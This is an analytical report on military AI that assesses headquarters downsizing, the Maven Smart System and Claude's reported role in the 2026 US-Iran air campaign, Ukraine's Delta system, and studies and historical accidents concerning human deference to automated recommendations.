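This fits DASH-3, where the software did best against people working outside their specialties. The DASH figures may overstate what AI would add for a team with an expert in every role, though few crews are staffed that way. Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a battle manager in DASH-2, said he lacked the training to make full use of other services' systems, and that the exercise had made him consider satellites for jobs he would normally give to an aircraft.

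### Smaller headquarters

If software can do part of a staff's work, a commander could plan faster with the same staff, or at the same pace with a smaller one. American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) argues for smaller command posts because the people added to headquarters to handle more information from air, space and computer networks now get in one another's way. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* calls the present staff system, which dates from Napoleon's time, too slow for a war with China.

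Coordination work grows faster than the number of staff sections. Six sections form 15 pairs that may need to agree, and ten sections form 45. Adding a cyber section brings in useful knowledge, but its plans have to fit with every other section's. A smaller headquarters also needs fewer vehicles and radios, which makes it easier to move and harder for drones and missiles to find.

*The Machine Staff* proposes cutting the people who produce information and mostly keeping those who coordinate it and are accountable for it. The cuts would start with people who collect data and assemble briefings. They would then extend, more cautiously, to people who analyze intelligence and draft options, because both tasks need interpretation. Experienced officers would then challenge the software's work instead of producing their own.

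In a hypothetical headquarters of 100 people, 60 produce information. If software lets 20 people do their work, the headquarters shrinks to 60. When an enemy jams the network, those 20 have to do by hand what 60 used to do. Spare people who look wasteful in peacetime help a headquarters survive a lost connection or the death of a section chief. In the Hawaii exercise, Colonel Adisa King, a brigade commander, pulled a paper map from his pocket to show what he relied on when the power went out.

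Wilcox and Metcalf think it is too early to reorganise staffs around AI agents. They report that the language models in War College experiments could not calculate reliably, reason properly about geography or remember long exchanges. Better models and aids like the Staff College's grid weaken that objection. They also argue that the officer who briefs a plan has to understand it and answer for the consequences, which is harder if software wrote most of it.

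AI also creates staff jobs. The Staff College organisers want every formation from brigade upwards to have dedicated knowledge managers and prompt engineers, who would prepare data and instructions for the software. The best DASH-3 score took a lot of preparation, so a headquarters that cut its planners without adding these specialists might not plan as fast as it expected.

No published experiment has compared a small AI-assisted headquarters with a full-sized one over a whole campaign. *The Machine Staff* suggests that the Pentagon pick one headquarters as a testbed. A useful trial would give both kinds of staff the same problem, cut their network connections halfway through and feed them some false reports, then compare the quality of their plans as well as how long each staff took.

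A short trial would still miss any gradual loss of experience among officers. The smaller staff needs officers experienced enough to tell when a plan is wrong, and officers have traditionally gained some of that experience by doing the routine work that software would take over. Mingus expects the skills that today's senior leaders grew up with to erode as the new technology develops. He told soldiers in Hawaii that he didn't know how to prevent this and that they would have to figure it out.

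## How far did AI speed up real military campaigns?

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of their 2026 war on Iran and about 13,000 in 38 days, using the Maven Smart System throughout. Maven almost certainly saved their staffs a lot of work. But the public evidence doesn't show that it determined the pace of the bombing, which also depended on a target list that staff had prepared before the war, the supply of aircraft and bombs, and the weakness of Iran's air defences.

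### From a satellite image to a strike

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the resulting system, built by Palantir, as a single map that combines drone video, satellite pictures, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024 the version at Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources of data.

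When a picture of the missile launcher reloading in the wood reaches Maven, a computer-vision model detects the launcher and draws a yellow box around it on an analyst's screen. The analyst checks the label, and if it looks right, the launcher becomes a possible target on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft and missile batteries that could hit it, and an officer compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike.

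*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the software passes the request up the chain of command, where somebody grants or refuses it. If it is granted, the order goes to the unit that will fire. Analysts later receive new pictures of the wood through the same system to judge the damage.

Much of the time saved comes from staff no longer having to move information by hand. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, says they used to move detections between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalls that they spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. If so, software that gathered the data but did not identify targets could make an analyst up to 33 times faster.

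Maven does not remove the other work in a planned strike. According to Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026), staff write the orders for aircraft up to two days ahead, so a fixed target that Maven finds in seconds may still wait two days for a bomber.

### Computer vision and the language model

Computer vision, the older part of Maven, has the narrow job of labelling objects in images. Soldiers told Probasco's team that one algorithm had become less accurate when the weather changed, and that they had worked with its developers to improve it.

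The language model processes text, answers questions and finds patterns across many detections. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, and Claude supplied Maven's language functions during the Iran war. For instance, an analyst could ask which launchers had moved at night that week instead of opening every report. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that commanders could also request lists of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance, and get new lists within minutes of a damage report.

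Defence officials say Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). At two minutes a page, 25,000 people would need eight hours to read that much. No headquarters would employ that many readers, so most of those pages would presumably have gone unread before Maven.

Claude's role in choosing targets is less clear. The Washington Post relied on three unnamed people familiar with the system, according to The News International's *Anthropic’s AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026). Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran*, another summary of the Post's story, reports that Maven and Claude together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. But the coordinates could have come from the older vision models, and the ranking from either part of the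 system. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* also says it is unclear how closely people supervised each AI function in Iran.

An anonymous American intelligence official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models had made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Lacey instead attributes the tenfold gain to language models and the fivefold gain to computer vision. Nobody can convert either version into minutes saved without knowing which task the official meant or who timed it.

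### Twenty people in place of two thousand

Probasco reports that the XVIII Airborne Corps, with 20 people, matched the performance of the 2,000-person time-critical targeting cell in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell as the most efficient in American history. This well-known comparison comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the corps developed Maven. Troops practised finding, approving and hitting targets, at first in simple simulations and later with live rounds.

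Taken literally, the comparison means each person did the work of a hundred. But Probasco's report, which is mainly about how the Army managed the project, does not give the number of targets either cell handled, the time each one took or the share that were wrong. Her team interviewed people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, many of whom had helped to build the system. Also, the 2003 cell was fighting a war, while the later one was shooting at practice targets.

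Army leaders hoped Maven would eventually let a firing unit make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared the work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. The XVIII Airborne Corps was much slower with difficult cases. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* presents the staff's ability to approve a sensitive target within two hours as an achievement. The corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave Maven a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*.

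### The pace of the Iran campaign

The US-Iran war began on 28 February 2026. The Jerusalem Post reported early running totals from Central Command of 900 targets on the first day, 300 on the second and 500 on the third. Officials later put the first day at more than 1,000. CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* found that the pace picked up between the seventh and tenth days, then settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. It averaged 273 a day in the final two weeks, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). The whole campaign averaged about 340 a day.

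Comparisons of this pace with the past disagree. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led Central Command, called the opening nearly "double the scale" of the 2003 attack on Iraq. A longer quotation in Israel National News suggests that he was including Israel's strikes. Kane and Chaudhry write that the tempo "more than doubled" that of 2003, while CSIS calls 1,000 targets in a day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven.

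If 1,000 targets was double the 2003 figure, American forces hit about 500 on the first day in 2003 without Maven, but if it was ten times the earlier limit, they could have hit only 100. The tenfold figure may refer to how many new targets a staff could process in a day, while the 2003 attack used targets that staff had prepared over months. That would also fit a claim from Manson's book, which Kane and Chaudhry cite, that Maven can now handle 5,000 targets a day. The daily limit would have risen tenfold from 100 to 1,000, then fivefold to 5,000.

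Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, makes a wider comparison in *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), using the numbers of targets that American and Israeli forces said they had hit. The table takes its figures for the earlier campaigns from Airwars and its total for Iran in 2026 from the Pentagon.

| Campaign | Reported targets | Average a day |
|---|---|---|
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months from 2014 | 3,000 | 16 |
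| Israel in Gaza, to 1 November 2023 | 11,000 in 23 days | 478 |
| United States in Yemen, 2025 | 1,000 in 52 days | 19 |
| Israel in Iran, June 2025 | 900 in 12 days | 75 |
| United States in Iran, 2026 | 13,000 in 38 days | 342 |

Airwars warns that forces don't all publish the same kind of figure. One target can take several strikes, and one strike can release several bombs, so some of the differences in the table may come from what each force counted. Israel also used AI to find targets in Gaza, so the highest average in the table can't serve as a baseline without AI.

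The Yemen campaign is more informative. Central Command had been using parts of Maven since at least 2024, yet in 2025 American forces hit Yemen at about the same daily rate as the coalition had hit Islamic State before Project Maven existed. A year later, the rate in Iran was 18 times higher. Maven had improved by then, and the Washington Post's sources said its pairing with Claude had matured. But the 2026 war was also far larger. According to Cooper, it began with more than 50,000 troops, 200 fighter aircraft and two aircraft carriers.

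### What set the pace

CSIS reports that American forces worked from Central Command's long-standing target list on the first day of the campaign. Israel's armed forces said, in a statement quoted by Hvylya, that they had worked with the Americans "for thousands of hours" on a bank of targets. AI may well have helped to build that list, but staff had months or years to do it, so finding a target in seconds instead of days would have made little difference to when the first bombs fell. An old list can also be wrong, and RUSI reports that the first-day strike on a school in Minab apparently relied on data about nine years out of date.

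CSIS attributes the later changes in pace mainly to weapons and air defences. After the opening day, commanders were probably saving long-range missiles, which cost around $3.5 million each. Once they had destroyed enough of Iran's air defences, aircraft could fly closer and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000, and the pace rose again. It then levelled off because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and probably also because the original target list was running out.

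Meanwhile, classified use of Maven rose 89 percent from one month to the next, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense (*‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*). Peak daily use of tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, rose about 45-fold (4,425 percent). Strikes did not rise with it. If Maven could really handle 5,000 targets a day, that was at least ten times as many as American forces were hitting after the tenth day, so something other than Maven's capacity was limiting strikes.

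The case that AI mattered is stronger for the middle and later weeks. After the first day, American forces struck about 12,000 more targets, or more than 320 a day for 37 days. Staff had to identify, check and plan any that were not on the original list, which is work that Maven speeds up. Airwars cites a report by the Israeli magazine +972 that, before October 2023, Israel's air force ran out of worthwhile targets when it attacked 100 to 200 a day. American forces might have run out too. Checking this would require the Pentagon to publish how many of the 13,000 targets staff found during the war.

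The Pentagon has published claims that are much harder to use. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) told Congress in May that Maven and a companion data platform had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". On the next page, Stanley wrote that the time needed to coordinate targeting had fallen "from weeks to hours". Going from one day to one second is an 86,400-fold gain, while one week to one hour is a 168-fold gain. Stanley may have meant different tasks, such as labelling an image and agreeing on a schedule of strikes, but the statement does not explain this.

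Stanley's office runs Maven, and Palantir sells it, so both have reasons to emphasize its role in the campaign. When Breaking Defense asked what the increased use of Maven had produced in Iran, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples.

### What the strikes achieved

By about the fifth day, Iran was firing 86 percent fewer ballistic missiles than on the first, according to the White House's *America’s Warriors Are Obliterating Iranian Terror Regime with Unrelenting Force* (2026). Heinrichs's *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* treats the drop as proof that the early strikes worked. It left American, Israeli and Gulf defences with fewer missiles to stop at a time when Gulf states were reportedly running short of interceptors. A force that had taken two weeks to strike the same sites would probably have faced more missiles.

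Yet American intelligence assessments from the spring found that Iran still had about 70 percent of its mobile launchers and of its pre-war missiles, according to The Irish Times' *US intelligence shows Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the figure for launchers was 75 percent. President Trump said in the same week that Iran had 18 or 19 percent of its missiles left.

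Some launchers may have survived but been unable to fire. Israel's armed forces said they had disabled 70 percent of Iran's ballistic missile launchers by the sixteenth day, a figure that could include launchers trapped in blocked tunnels. The official who spoke to the Inquirer said Iran had since reopened almost all its underground stores. Iran may also have chosen to fire less to save missiles and keep its launchers hidden. In either case, the bombing usefully reduced launches for a few weeks but did not destroy these launchers.

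Quick decisions should help against mobile launchers, but so many survived in Iran that reaching them seems to have been a harder problem than deciding quickly. Farzin Nadimi, an expert on Iran's missiles, told The Philadelphia Inquirer in March that at least half the arsenal was in hardened sites that air power could not easily reach. Software can find the entrance to such a site in seconds, but finding it faster does not help a bomb get through the rock above the missiles.

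The pace also used up weapons. American forces spent $5.6 billion on munitions in the first 48 hours, according to a Pentagon figure cited by Sandboxx. They later ran down their stocks of Tomahawk missiles and Patriot interceptors, according to Oman Observer's *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities*. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that Stanley asked whether the supply chain could support such a pace for months or years. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* adds that the war showed a need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of munitions stocks.

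Cooper told senators that his forces had achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days and that Iran could no longer attack on its former scale, according to the Department of War. That may be a fair account of what the bombing had done by early April, when a ceasefire began, but the political results were much weaker. In July, *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 2026) argued that Iran was dictating the terms of peace. *6 Months Into The Iran War* (Raufoglu) reported that six months after the first strikes, the conflict was unresolved and Iran still had leverage over the Strait of Hormuz. In October, Western officials said that Iran was rebuilding its missile and drone factories, which the White House disputed (Ben Ari, 2026, *Iran rebuilds missile and drone factories, replenishes arsenal despite US-Israeli strikes*).

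### Did Iran's command fall behind?

Cooper said in March that AI helped American leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react". This is close to Boyd's theory, which the campaign tested severely against Iran. The White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets hit by American forces, and American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the head of its National Security Council, Ali Larijani.

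Tehran lost some control over its forces. After Iranian strikes on Oman, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, blamed a mistake by units that their superiors could not reach directly, according to The Soufan Center (2026). He said units were isolated and acting on general instructions "given to them in advance".

They carried on firing, however, because Iran had prepared for this. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which controls Iran's missiles, reorganised around 2009 so that each of the 31 provinces had its own headquarters and chain of command, as RFE/RL explains. Provincial commanders have therefore already learned to operate without the leaders in Tehran, and can continue if those leaders are killed.

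Boyd's theory predicts that the slower side will become more confused as its errors build up. A month into the war, the Philadelphia Inquirer reported that analysts thought Iran had instead refined its timing and choice of targets. Nearly 70 percent of the drones and missiles that Saudi Arabia reported intercepting in the first three weeks were heading for its oil-rich Eastern Province or for particular oil facilities, which looks more like planning than confusion. But CSIS thinks damage to Iran's command may have contributed to the early fall in launches.

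Nobody has published how long Iranian commanders took to make decisions, so this case is not enough to determine whether the Americans decided and acted faster than the Iranians could respond. It does show that a force can keep fighting when the enemy's headquarters makes decisions faster, if it has delegated authority beforehand. Delegating authority also left Iran with less control over its own units, as the attacks on Oman showed.

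Iran also targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain with drones and missiles early in the war, according to Stanley's statement to Congress. He did not say whether those attacks slowed any military system.

### Ukraine's Delta

The war in Ukraine gives a better idea of how such software performs when both sides can adapt and jam signals. Ukraine's main battle-management system, Delta, combines reports and drone video into a shared picture of the front. Units record more than 6,600 hits on enemy targets in it every day, according to the Ministry of Defence's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. In early 2026, the ministry added a module that lets commanders at company level and above see the results of drone missions without paper reports.

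Ukraine's daily figure is about 19 times the American average in Iran, but Ukraine and the United States count very different things. A target in Delta can be one soldier, a shelter or a small drone, while many of the American targets were headquarters, factories and air-defence sites. Ukrainian units also earn points for hits that reviewers verify, which gives them a reason to record every hit. Delta also records drone crews' hits, many of which the crews would have made without it.

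Euromaidan Press' *Data-driven warfare* reports that Delta's AI detects enemy equipment in an average of 2.2 seconds, with 70 percent accuracy for unique units. If that means 30 of every 100 alerts are mislabeled, somebody has to catch those mistakes. The software could still help a tired operator watching several video feeds, but detection is only a small part of the time from sighting to strike.

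Faster strikes have not produced a quick victory in Ukraine. UK Defence Journal reports the Ukrainian ministry's claim that Ukrainian drones hit more than a million targets in roughly the first seven months of 2026, but in October Ukraine was still fending off Russian attacks. Russia also has fast drones and sensors, and neither side gains an advantage over the other if both halve their decision cycles.

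It can also be unclear from the numbers which side is adapting. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reports in *Ukrainian defenders have neutralized over 260,000 enemy UAVs* that verified hits on Russia's multirotor drones rose from 14,071 in June to 19,945 in July. Hits may have risen 42 percent because Ukrainian crews became better at shooting the drones down or because Russia sent more of them.

Both Delta and Maven depend on communications, which can fail even without jamming. TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a Polish article based on Reuters reporting, says that in 2026 Starshield, the military version of the Starlink satellite service, stopped working on fast-moving platforms, making it harder for Ukraine to use interceptor drones against Russian attacks. American and Ukrainian officials and SpaceX's chief, Elon Musk, gave conflicting accounts of the cause, and some Ukrainian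 and European officials suspected a political motive.

The episode added to European worries about Maven, which NATO's military headquarters bought in 2025 and declared fully operational in June 2026. A Palantir executive told Reuters that neither the company nor the American government can turn the software off remotely. In April, Germany's cyber commander had already ruled out buying Maven because he found it unthinkable that a private company's employees should have access to a national military database.

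## Do people defer too readily to a machine's recommendation?

In the few published experiments, soldiers deferred to AI less than many critics of military AI feared. Israeli personnel were less willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from software than when it came from a human analyst. West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians of a similar age. But the participants in these studies faced no real enemy. In two well-known accidents, crews were under real pressure. One shot down an allied jet after trusting a wrong label on its radar screen, and the other shot down an airliner after overlooking correct data on its displays.

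### Wrong acts and missed acts

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, or failing to act because the machine gave no alert. If Maven draws its yellow box around a timber lorry instead of a missile launcher, and an analyst passes the lorry on as a target, psychologists call that an error of commission. If Maven misses a launcher under camouflage netting, and the analyst looks only inside the boxes, that is an error of omission. Omissions are harder to study in real operations because investigators can check the log for targets that analysts approved, but not for launchers that nobody noticed.

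Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) points out that a person who avoids automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms, and may simply use them well. People often become averse after seeing a system make a mistake, even if it is normally very reliable.

People who over-rely on a system use its output instead of looking for information themselves. This shortcut is often sensible. An analyst whose software has been right 500 times in a row learns that checking is mostly wasted effort. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

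A more accurate system can still lead to fewer mistakes overall, even if analysts check it less carefully. Suppose a poor system gets 200 of every 1,000 labels wrong and wary analysts catch 90 percent of the errors, so 20 get through. A better system gets ten wrong, and its complacent analysts catch only one, so nine get through. The danger comes when conditions change. If the enemy introduces a new decoy and the better system starts to get 200 labels wrong, analysts who still catch only one in ten will let 180 through.

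### An aircraft-spotting test in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied how people's background in AI affects their reliance on it. They surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds with seven or ten seconds to answer and no clear view of the whole aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing.

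According to the researchers' model, people with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 percent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. A soldier who has used a chatbot for a few months might be impressed by it without knowing where it goes wrong.

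The right-hand end of the curve is based on relatively few people. Three-quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background whose highest score was 0.86, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly. The survey also compared different people at one time rather than following the same people as they learned more.

A bigger difficulty is that changing an answer isn't necessarily automation bias, since some of the changes were improvements. The researchers decided at random whether each piece of advice was right. The summary figures suggest that right and wrong advice were about equally common, which would make the advisers no better than chance. The respondents didn't know this, and many of them needed help. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft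 apart has good reason to listen to an extensively tested adviser, so the curve mainly shows how readily people change their minds.

One result comes closer to measuring good judgment. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were improvements rose with AI background, from around 50 percent to nearly 70 percent. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to follow a recommendation, and were not just refusing to change their answers.

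Respondents also deferred to human advisers. Of the four kinds of adviser, a well-trained human analyst persuaded them most often. When the adviser was still in testing, respondents were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main comparison uses only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

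| Result | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers that were right | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials and the civilians in 143 of 1,592. Both totals include trials in which the advice was right, so the estimates of 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians better reflect how often bad advice misled people. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex.

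The cadets also responded more than the civilians to how much testing the adviser had undergone. They changed their answers 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6 percent when it was not, while the civilians changed theirs 11.7 and 11.4 percent of the time. An army would want its officers to respond to evidence of testing, although in this experiment the description had no connection with whether the advice was right.

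The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less reliable. Kahn and colleagues conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice, and that the cadets did no better than civilians. But they counted anyone who did not change their answer after correct advice as averse. As they acknowledge, a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it, without distrusting the machine.

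The totals have another problem. If the advice was right in about half the trials and people rejected correct advice in 45 percent of all trials, they rejected about nine in ten correct recommendations. That is hard to believe, unless the count includes people who were already right and had nothing to change. The paper describes limiting the comparison to advice that contradicted the first answer, but 702 civilians would have played only about 1,560 easy rounds with AI advice of any kind, close to the 1,592 in the comparison. If the count includes trials in which the adviser merely agreed, the similar totals don't show that cadets and civilians were equally averse to AI advice.

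The finding on wrong advice is better supported, but it does not show that military training made the difference. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and the cadets took it three years later. Kahn and colleagues reply that spotting aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. The civilians also came from nine countries, and 57 percent were women, compared with 28 percent of the cadets. West Point selects its students, and fewer than half of the 529 invited cadets completed the survey. AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice in the researchers' model, which counts against the simplest explanation, that the cadets did better because they knew more about AI.

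The test could not measure errors of omission, because it prompted participants for an answer in every round. It also took a median of 12 minutes, and no lives depended on the answers. An officer in the tenth hour of a night shift, with a queue of targets and a commander asking for results, might check far less carefully than the same person did as a cadet in the test.

### Soldiers who trusted people more than software

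*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports the most realistic published test, two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave them more detailed information. Shereshevsky, who ran the study with two colleagues, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that they found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

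The result challenges scholars who assume that officers will approve whatever software proposes. But an officer can trust software less than a colleague and still trust it more than its error rate justifies. To measure that, researchers would need to include recommendations they knew were wrong and count how many the officers caught. A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) also suggested that the participants, who knew that researchers were studying them, may have been more careful than the operators in Gaza who reportedly approved targets in as little as 20 seconds.

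A project for the Australian Army Research Centre put people in realistic simulations where they had to make moral decisions about lethal force, and monitored what they did instead of only asking for their opinions. The findings suggest that people working with an AI tool may not always take its data into account, although most researchers assume they will.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, studied what would make more senior officers trust AI. In October 2023, officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges each rated their trust in nine versions of an imaginary AI system used in a large war. Features such as the system's precision, its purpose and the number of civilian deaths varied at random. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets a researcher estimate how much each feature matters when people judge several at once.

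On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.59 for a moderately precise system and 0.70 for the most precise. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more when people kept some control. International regulation also increased their trust. Fear of falling behind a rival is one of the main arguments for adopting AI quickly, and Lushenko had expected officers to trust AI more if America's adversaries were using it. The article does not highlight such an effect.

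Lushenko measured what officers said about trust, but they might behave differently when using a real system. The scenarios also told them how precise the system was and how many people had died, which a commander would have to estimate. The officers' preference for precise systems is reasonable, but people are likely to check those systems least.

### A Patriot crew and a British jet

Early on 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew saw the radar symbol for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming directly at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's equipment should answer automatically, but got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

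The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Army trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training did not focus on recognising false alarms. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The inquiry found many causes besides this apparent error of commission by a human in the loop. The Patriot's computer used broad criteria based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, although it needed to recognise only those Iraq might fire. The Tornado's IFF equipment had failed, apparently without any warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States,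 so its crew had a limited picture of the surrounding airspace.

The crew checked the label before firing. But the Patriot system already treated a missing IFF reply as one sign of a hostile missile, so the crew's check partly relied on the same evidence as the label. A call to a headquarters that knew where the Tornados were would have given the crew new information.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found the crew had followed its procedures and fired in what it perceived as self-defence. That makes automation bias an incomplete explanation. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's procedures call for operators to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the senior people who wrote them are at fault. A second Patriot accident in 2003 killed an American Navy pilot, bringing the total to three deaths. Horowitz and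 Kahn describe both accidents as a complicated mixture of human and machine failures, made easier by an organisation that favoured automated settings.

### The Vincennes and a climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people aboard. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the event from recordings made by the ship's Aegis combat system. The airliner climbed steadily and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. Yet the crew told the captain that the plane was descending and gaining speed, and several sailors later remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet.

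The confusion began when an operator received a military IFF code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis recorded only a different code for the airliner. The military code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left. The operator had to move his equipment's search range by hand to follow an aircraft, and he seems to have left it on the airfield.

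Once the crew believed an F-14 was attacking, some of them misread or ignored the evidence against it. A Navy medical team suggested this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people reject information that doesn't fit the story they already believe. The officer advising the captain on air defence could have seen the altitude rising on the display in front of him, but he relied on his colleagues' reports because he had no reason to doubt them. Another officer warned that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, concluded that stress and "unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*.

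Kahn and colleagues cite the case as an example of algorithm aversion, saying that Aegis correctly identified an airliner and the crew rejected the identification. The official record contradicts them. In endorsing the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. Aegis supplied a position, a speed, an altitude and a code, which people had to interpret. The crew's mistake was the opposite of the Patriot crew's in that its main system was right and the people were wrong. But the crew had no machine recommendation to reject, and its first mistake was to believe an electronic signal.

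Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. Crowe thought the reports alone were unlikely to have determined the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. General George Crist, who led Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". By his account, about seven minutes passed between the first detection and the order to fire, and the captain had less than a minute to make the final decision.

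### What reduces over-reliance

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, recommend training and better design and procedures. They draw on accidents involving Tesla cars, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and American air defences. Case studies like these are useful for finding remedies, but they can't show how many mistakes a remedy would prevent.

The evidence for training is encouraging but weak. The cadets' results fit the idea that military education helps, but cadets were not randomly assigned to attend West Point. Horowitz and Kahn's curve suggests that a short course could backfire. If a soldier with no background in AI learned just enough to reach the middle of the curve, the chance of changing an answer on AI advice would rise from 20 to 25 percent. To test this, researchers could give the course to some soldiers but not others, then compare how well the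 two groups reject wrong advice.

The Patriot inquiry supports more specific training in recognising false alarms, which crews never have to do if they practise only against real threats. Instructors could include friendly aircraft with broken IFF equipment in exercises, and score crews on whether they hold fire on those aircraft as well as on whether they stop missiles.

Better displays might have helped the crew of the Vincennes. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so officers had to look at smaller displays or listen to reports. Crowe recommended adding an indicator of whether an aircraft was ascending or descending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. These were sensible responses to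 one accident, but the inquiry did not test whether they would work.

In the Israeli experiment, more detailed explanations made officers as willing to act on the software's information as on a human analyst's, and the abstract says they led to more thoughtful evaluation. That helps if the software is right, but a convincing explanation could also make a mistake harder to spot. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found explanations can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or take too much effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI. It also found that the most effective designs make people engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

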